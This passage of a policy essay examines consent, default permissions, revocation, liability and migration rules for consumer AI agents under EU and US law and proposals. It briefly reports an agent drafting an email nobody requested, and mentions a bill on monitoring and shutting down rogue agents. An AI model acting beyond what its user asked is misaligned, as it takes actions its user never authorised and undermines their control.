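The GDPR requires consent to be specific, and its rule on defaults limits data processing to what is necessary for a specific purpose. But an agent's purpose is often to do whatever its user wants next. If the vendor states the purpose as "to help you manage your life", almost any access counts as necessary, and the rule no longer limits it. European regulators have long treated phrases such as "improving users' experience" as too vague, and the vendor's phrase is at least as vague.

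A narrow purpose has the opposite problem of covering too little. If Nora consents on Monday to "sorting newsletters", the agent can't lawfully search her mail for a dentist's phone number on Tuesday without a new legal basis. Asking for access when a task first needs it would solve much of this, because the user's request supplies the purpose. This works less well for an agent that watches the mailbox and decides for itself what might be useful.

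### Open-source tools

Suppose Nora moves from Hermes to OpenClaw on her own computer and presses Enter at the question about importing credentials, where "yes" is already selected. If the developers never receive her data, the GDPR probably doesn't make them responsible for processing it. Nora's own use is exempt. The company that runs the model receives parts of her mail and has duties, but it didn't design the screen. So probably nobody is accountable under privacy law for preselecting "yes".

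The Cyber Resilience Act will close only part of this gap. It exempts open-source software that its developers don't supply commercially, and it puts lighter duties, with no fines, on foundations and similar bodies that support such software. A company that makes money from its open-source agent would have to meet the full requirements from December 2027. Two import tools with identical screens could face different rules if only one project sells a paid plan.

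### Business users

When an administrator connects an agent to a company's mailboxes, most consumer law doesn't apply because the buyer isn't a consumer, though the FTC can still protect small businesses from deception. Privacy law still protects the employees, but their consent is rarely valid because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The employer needs another legal basis for processing their data, and the administrator's click on "Accept" doesn't provide one because it is an instruction to a supplier.

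The GDPR makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, responsible for the defaults. The controller is usually the vendor for a consumer product, but at work it is usually the employer, and the vendor processes data on the employer's behalf. The regulation only encourages software makers to build products that help their customers comply. A firm with ten employees that buys ChatGPT Business, where apps are on by default, is therefore legally responsible for a setting that OpenAI chose and that perhaps nobody at the firm has looked at.

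## What new rules have been proposed, and what are the objections?

The laws described so far were not written with an agent's setup screen in mind. In 2026 the European Commission and an American senator each proposed rules that come closer to covering such screens, but neither proposal is in force.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices, which 27 countries each wrote into national law, with one regulation that applies directly. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and similar practices. Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed the text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so even if both institutions agreed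 by the end of 2027, the rules would not bind Nora's vendor until late 2028.

Article 10 would forbid businesses to run an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act has almost the same wording but covers only online platforms. The new ban would cover every business with an online interface, including providers of private assistants. A vendor might object that connecting a mailbox for free isn't a commercial decision. That would be harder to argue under the proposal, which counts merely continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

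The proposal also blacklists ten designs. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An agent that asks for someone's contacts every morning after they decline would clearly risk falling under the last of these. The Commission itself could add designs to the list, and in large cross-border cases it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

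AI agents that act for people are among the proposal's subjects, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well there.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Partly to promote competition, the bill would require large platforms to let outside agents act for a user on the same terms as the user. The agents would owe that user duties like those of a trustee. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that this would let start-ups compete on equal terms with the biggest companies.

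The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would apply to platforms with more than 50 million American customers. It would prohibit an agent from acting against its user's directions or reasonable expectations, and no contract or consent could waive that duty. Robb's expectation that Muse would ask before anyone visited could therefore outweigh the setting he had switched on. Each affected user would count as a separate violation, so a harmful default that affected a million people could produce a million violations.

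Another American bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, has sponsors from both parties. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that it concerns finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. It does not cover what consumers accept during setup.

### Standards and guidance

Warner's draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or write standards for delegating limited authority to an agent, revoking it in real time and recording what the agent does. NIST had already started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 and published a concept paper that month, aimed mainly at organisations, on identifying and authorising agents.

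The IETF draft by Chen and colleagues is an individual submission with no formal standing and expires on 6 January 2027. It describes what OAuth lacks for agents but, by design, proposes no solution.

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office set out early views on agents in January 2026. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority advised businesses that they are responsible for what their agents do to customers. Neither document sets rules on which permissions a consumer's agent may start with.

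### Seven possible rules

| Rule | Nearest official text | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| No preselected high-risk permissions | Digital Fairness Act, Article 10, in general terms | Install the product and record what is on |
| Fresh consent after a migration | AI AGENT Act draft, for some transfers | Move a test account and try the old permissions |
| Revocation as easy as granting | GDPR, for consent; the AI AGENT Act draft requires an easy method | Count the steps both ways, then retry the action |
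| Expiry of unused access | Apparently none for agents | Leave a test connection idle |
| Reports on acceptance rates and interface tests | Apparently none for agents | Compare the reports with the vendor's logs |
| Independent audits of setup flows | AI AGENT Act draft, through certification | Have a second auditor repeat a sample |
| Liability for harmful defaults | Apparently none specific to defaults | Leave it to courts, case by case |

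### Permissions that start switched on

A ban on preselection would stop vendors from giving agents permission to send, spend, delete or disclose by default. The EU already requires online shops to refund paid extras added through a pre-ticked box. Article 14 of the Digital Fairness Act would go further for children by requiring games to keep paid virtual currencies off until a parent approves them.

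The cookie and survey experiments suggest that a ban would change few users' decisions to connect a mailbox, but many more of their decisions about extras, such as training on their mail. It might also only delay some decisions, since Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" and then approved much of the overreach.

The approval mode needs separate rules. A law requiring every agent to start by asking the user about everything would rule out Claude Code's default automated reviewer, which blocked many more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A sensible ban would cover what an agent can do but let vendors preselect an additional check. Legislators would also have to list the high-risk actions themselves, because vendors could otherwise avoid the ban by reclassifying them.

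Vendors will object that people lose useful features when those features start switched off. The Commission accepted a version of this argument when it considered requiring features such as autoplay and endless scrolling to be off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this hard to accept, since 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't measure public opinion. With agents, people can lose little when a feature starts switched off if the agent offers it when a task needs it.

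### Revocation and expiry

A rule that access must be as easy to revoke as to grant would have changed Claude Cowork's folder permissions, which users couldn't withdraw in the app. Counting clicks wouldn't be enough to check compliance, because a quick disconnect button may leave some access in place. Inspectors should also test whether the agent can still do what it did before the user disconnected it.

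Current standards make a thorough disconnect button hard to build. Chen and colleagues point out that OAuth's revocation standard cancels one token at a time. A user can't cancel a task, such as planning a picnic, and have every permission for it disappear, and someone selling a house has no standard way to withdraw all the permissions their home hub holds. Vendors could build their own systems, but each would work differently, so it would help if the law's deadline came after a common standard was in place.

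The best evidence on expiry comes from banking. EU rules originally made people who linked a budgeting app to their bank account prove their identity to the bank again every 90 days. Many let the connection lapse. In 2022 the UK replaced this with a simpler confirmation inside the app, and in 2023 the EU extended the period to 180 days. A 2024 US rule would have limited each authorisation to a year, but the regulator began reconsidering it in 2025.

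All of these rules use fixed periods. A rule that ended only unused access would interrupt fewer people. Such a rule is workable, since Android already removes permissions from apps that people haven't opened for a few months.

### Can outsiders check a setup flow?

Suppose a vendor tests five versions of its connection screen and ships the one with the highest acceptance rate. If it had to report the results to a regulator, it would also have to explain its choice. The regulator would need complete records, because vendors, like researchers who test nudges, can leave out results that don't suit them.

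It would also need the acceptance rate on a neutral version of the same screen for comparison. Vendors would want the reports kept confidential, which seems fair. A more serious risk is that some vendors would stop testing to avoid creating evidence against themselves, so the duty would have to include a minimum amount of testing.

Outside audits already exist on a small scale. Rijo (2026), in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, reports that seven researchers counted 788 privacy settings and actions across 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 14 of the 29 products where the question applied documented a way to stop the sale or sharing of data for advertising, and six of the 30 let users block human review. An audit of documented settings can miss settings that don't work. Michael and Roesner found Claude's unrequested email draft only because they ran the task.

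The legal scholar Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, objects that Warner's draft assumes technology that doesn't exist yet, such as reliable records of why an agent acted. The lack of this technology is a serious problem for judging an agent's loyalty, but it matters much less for auditing setup. An auditor doesn't need to know anything about the model's reasoning to see which box is ticked, or to disconnect the mailbox and check whether the agent can still read it.

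Under the draft, an agent would be presumed to comply if it had a certificate from a body that the FTC recognises. A certifier may not earn most of its revenue from any single provider, but one that earned 45% from each of two large providers would qualify and would have good reason to please both. Goodman also doubts the FTC's independence, because in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. An agency that can remove agents from a register could use that power for political ends.

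### Who pays when a default causes harm?

Neither proposal clearly settles who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that S. 5051 doesn't divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, finds a similar gap in European law.

Liability would give vendors a reason to choose careful defaults without requiring a regulator to list every dangerous one. The vendor sets the default for millions of people, sees what goes wrong and can easily change the setting, while Nora can do none of this. Even with liability, she would struggle to prove that she would have chosen differently. If the harm depended on a permission she never actively selected, a court could presume that she would have chosen differently unless the vendor showed otherwise.

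The likely side effect is more prompts. If clicking "Allow" shifted the loss to Nora, her vendor would have a reason to ask for a click before every action, and she would soon stop reading the prompts. The presumption should therefore still apply if she clicks "Allow" on a prompt that left out important facts, such as that "report.csv" contained raw invoices.

The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover only some of the harm an agent can cause. They treat software as a product and cover the destruction of private data, so they might apply if a defective agent emptied someone's personal inbox. They probably wouldn't apply to a leaked bank balance, because a loss of privacy isn't enough by itself. There is little evidence to support extending liability further, and nobody can estimate what that would cost without knowing how often defaults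 cause harm.

### The warning from cookie banners

Domínguez de Olazábal worries that badly designed controls will repeat the history of cookie banners. Companies made the consent process hard to get through, people grew frustrated, and critics used that frustration as an argument against privacy law itself.

Weak enforcement was partly to blame. Few of the British websites that Nouwens and colleagues checked made refusing as easy as accepting, so most of the banners people disliked weren't what the law intended. But even well-designed banners would be tiresome, because people see them on site after site. Someone who connects ten services and answers two high-risk questions about each faces 20 questions in total, perhaps over several years. A law that required consent before every action would be far worse than cookie banners.

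The EU has been trying to reduce the number of cookie banners. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting people refuse cookies with one click, barring websites from asking again for six months, and requiring them to obey preferences that a browser sends automatically. An agent could send preferences the same way. Nora would state once that nobody may train on her mail, and each connector would pass the instruction on. The researchers in Rijo's article found no field for privacy preferences in the Model Context Protocol or in Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents. They built eight prototypes to show that a request can include such a signal, but no company has to use it.

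Another objection is that Europe already has enough rules. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises an article arguing that existing laws partly cover many of the practices the act targets. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that it has spread anyway. A blacklist helps mainly because the regulator no longer has to prove in each case that a familiar trick is unfair, but it doesn't address a shortage of inspectors.

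### Small developers and new interfaces

Warner's draft could burden individuals, because its definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent only for herself. If Nora ran Hermes on her own computer, she would have to register with the FTC before her agent could use a platform's official interface. The FTC might accept a form in which she vouches for herself, but few hobbyists would know to file one. An exemption for personal use would fix this without weakening the duties of commercial vendors.

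The Digital Fairness Act has roughly the opposite gap: it regulates businesses that deal with consumers, so a volunteer project could probably keep a preselected "yes" for importing credentials. One answer is to regulate the services that issue the tokens. Google's consent window appears whether the agent comes from OpenAI or from a student, so a rule about such windows would protect both sets of users and bind only a few large companies. It would also give those companies more say over which rival agents can connect. Warner's draft tries to limit this by requiring platforms to tell the FTC each time they refuse an agent on security or privacy grounds, and by letting the agent's provider appeal.

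Rules about screens may also become outdated. Busch points out that much of EU consumer law is designed for a human looking at a screen, whereas agents increasingly deal directly with other software. He recommends building consent and redress into the technical protocols, which he calls "compliance by protocol". He also notes that EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but offers no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. The rules therefore don't clearly cover a case where Nora's old agent presses "Continue" on a manipulative setup screen.

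Warner's bill has a similar gap. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it is written for agents that enter a platform through a separate access point and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser. ChatGPT's agent mode worked much like that in June. A rule about results would hold up better than a rule about on-screen boxes. For example, "An agent may not delete a user's mail unless the user has taken a step to allow deletion" would apply equally to a screen, a spoken request and an installation by another agent.

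Busch thinks waiting is riskier than acting early, because the EU's platform laws came after a few companies had already become dominant. This is a reasonable argument for flexible rules, but a weaker one for setting details such as a 90-day expiry now.

### Moving data without moving authority

Easy migration weakens dominant companies. Goodman compares Warner's approach to the rules that made it easier for Americans to leave a phone carrier by letting them keep their number. In Europe, the GDPR already gives people a right to get the data they provided in a machine-readable form and, where technically feasible, to have one company send it directly to another. Regulators read this right as excluding a company's own inferences, so an agent's note that Nora prefers morning appointments may not transfer, although she would probably miss it.

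A duty to obtain fresh consent works against this, because people who leave have to answer questions that people who stay do not. Suppose 1,000 people start moving away from a dominant agent, and at each question 3% (an invented figure) of those still in the process give up. If the importer asks for a single "yes" to everything, 970 finish. With the four questions in the redesigned migration described earlier, 885 finish, and with a separate question for each of the 36 items, only 334 do. This pattern explains why a dominant vendor might welcome a strict consent rule, and why the rule should allow grouped questions about low-risk items.

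Warner's draft comes closest to requiring fresh consent. An agent would need the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization" to transfer its authority to an agent that someone else operates. Answering "yes" to "Import your setup from OpenClaw?" is express but not very specific. The clause might not cover that import anyway, because Hermes reads OpenClaw's folder itself and OpenClaw transfers nothing. And if Nora runs both programs on her own computer, she operates both, so neither agent is operated by someone else.

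Moving a phone number doesn't hand the new carrier the customer's bank login, and an agent migration could keep data and authority apart in a similar way:

1. The old vendor exports memories, routines and preferences as ordinary data, which the new agent can load at once.
2. It adds a list of connections and standing permissions, with their scopes and the date of last use, but without tokens or keys.
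3. The new agent turns the list into proposals and leaves out whatever the user no longer uses. If a memory includes a permission, such as leave to answer the landlord without asking, the agent treats it as one more proposal.
4. The user approves each connection at the service that holds the data, and that service issues a new token.
5. The user ends the old agent's access from the same list.

A new vendor would lose little under this arrangement, since users could consult the list instead of having to remember what they had connected. The law could require the old vendor to supply the list in a standard format. An inspector could then import a file and check that the new agent can't reach any account until the user approves a connection. Nobody appears to have formally proposed this whole sequence.

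British bank switching suggests that the separation needn't be absolute. A customer who uses the national switching service can move all their regular payments with one instruction, within seven working days. This works because each payment authority is limited to a named collector, and the banks refund charges if the switch goes wrong. A permission to send email isn't limited to a named recipient and comes with no such guarantee. Narrow permissions, such as reading one calendar, could reasonably move as a group after the user has seen them.

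The rule would also have to cover upgrades by the same vendor, such as Google's replacement of Assistant with Gemini. Otherwise, a rival's new users would have to approve their connections again while a dominant company could give its existing users a more capable agent without asking, and the rule would mainly protect the dominant company. Because Google runs Gmail and Gemini, Gemini should have to go through the same consent window as other companies' agents.
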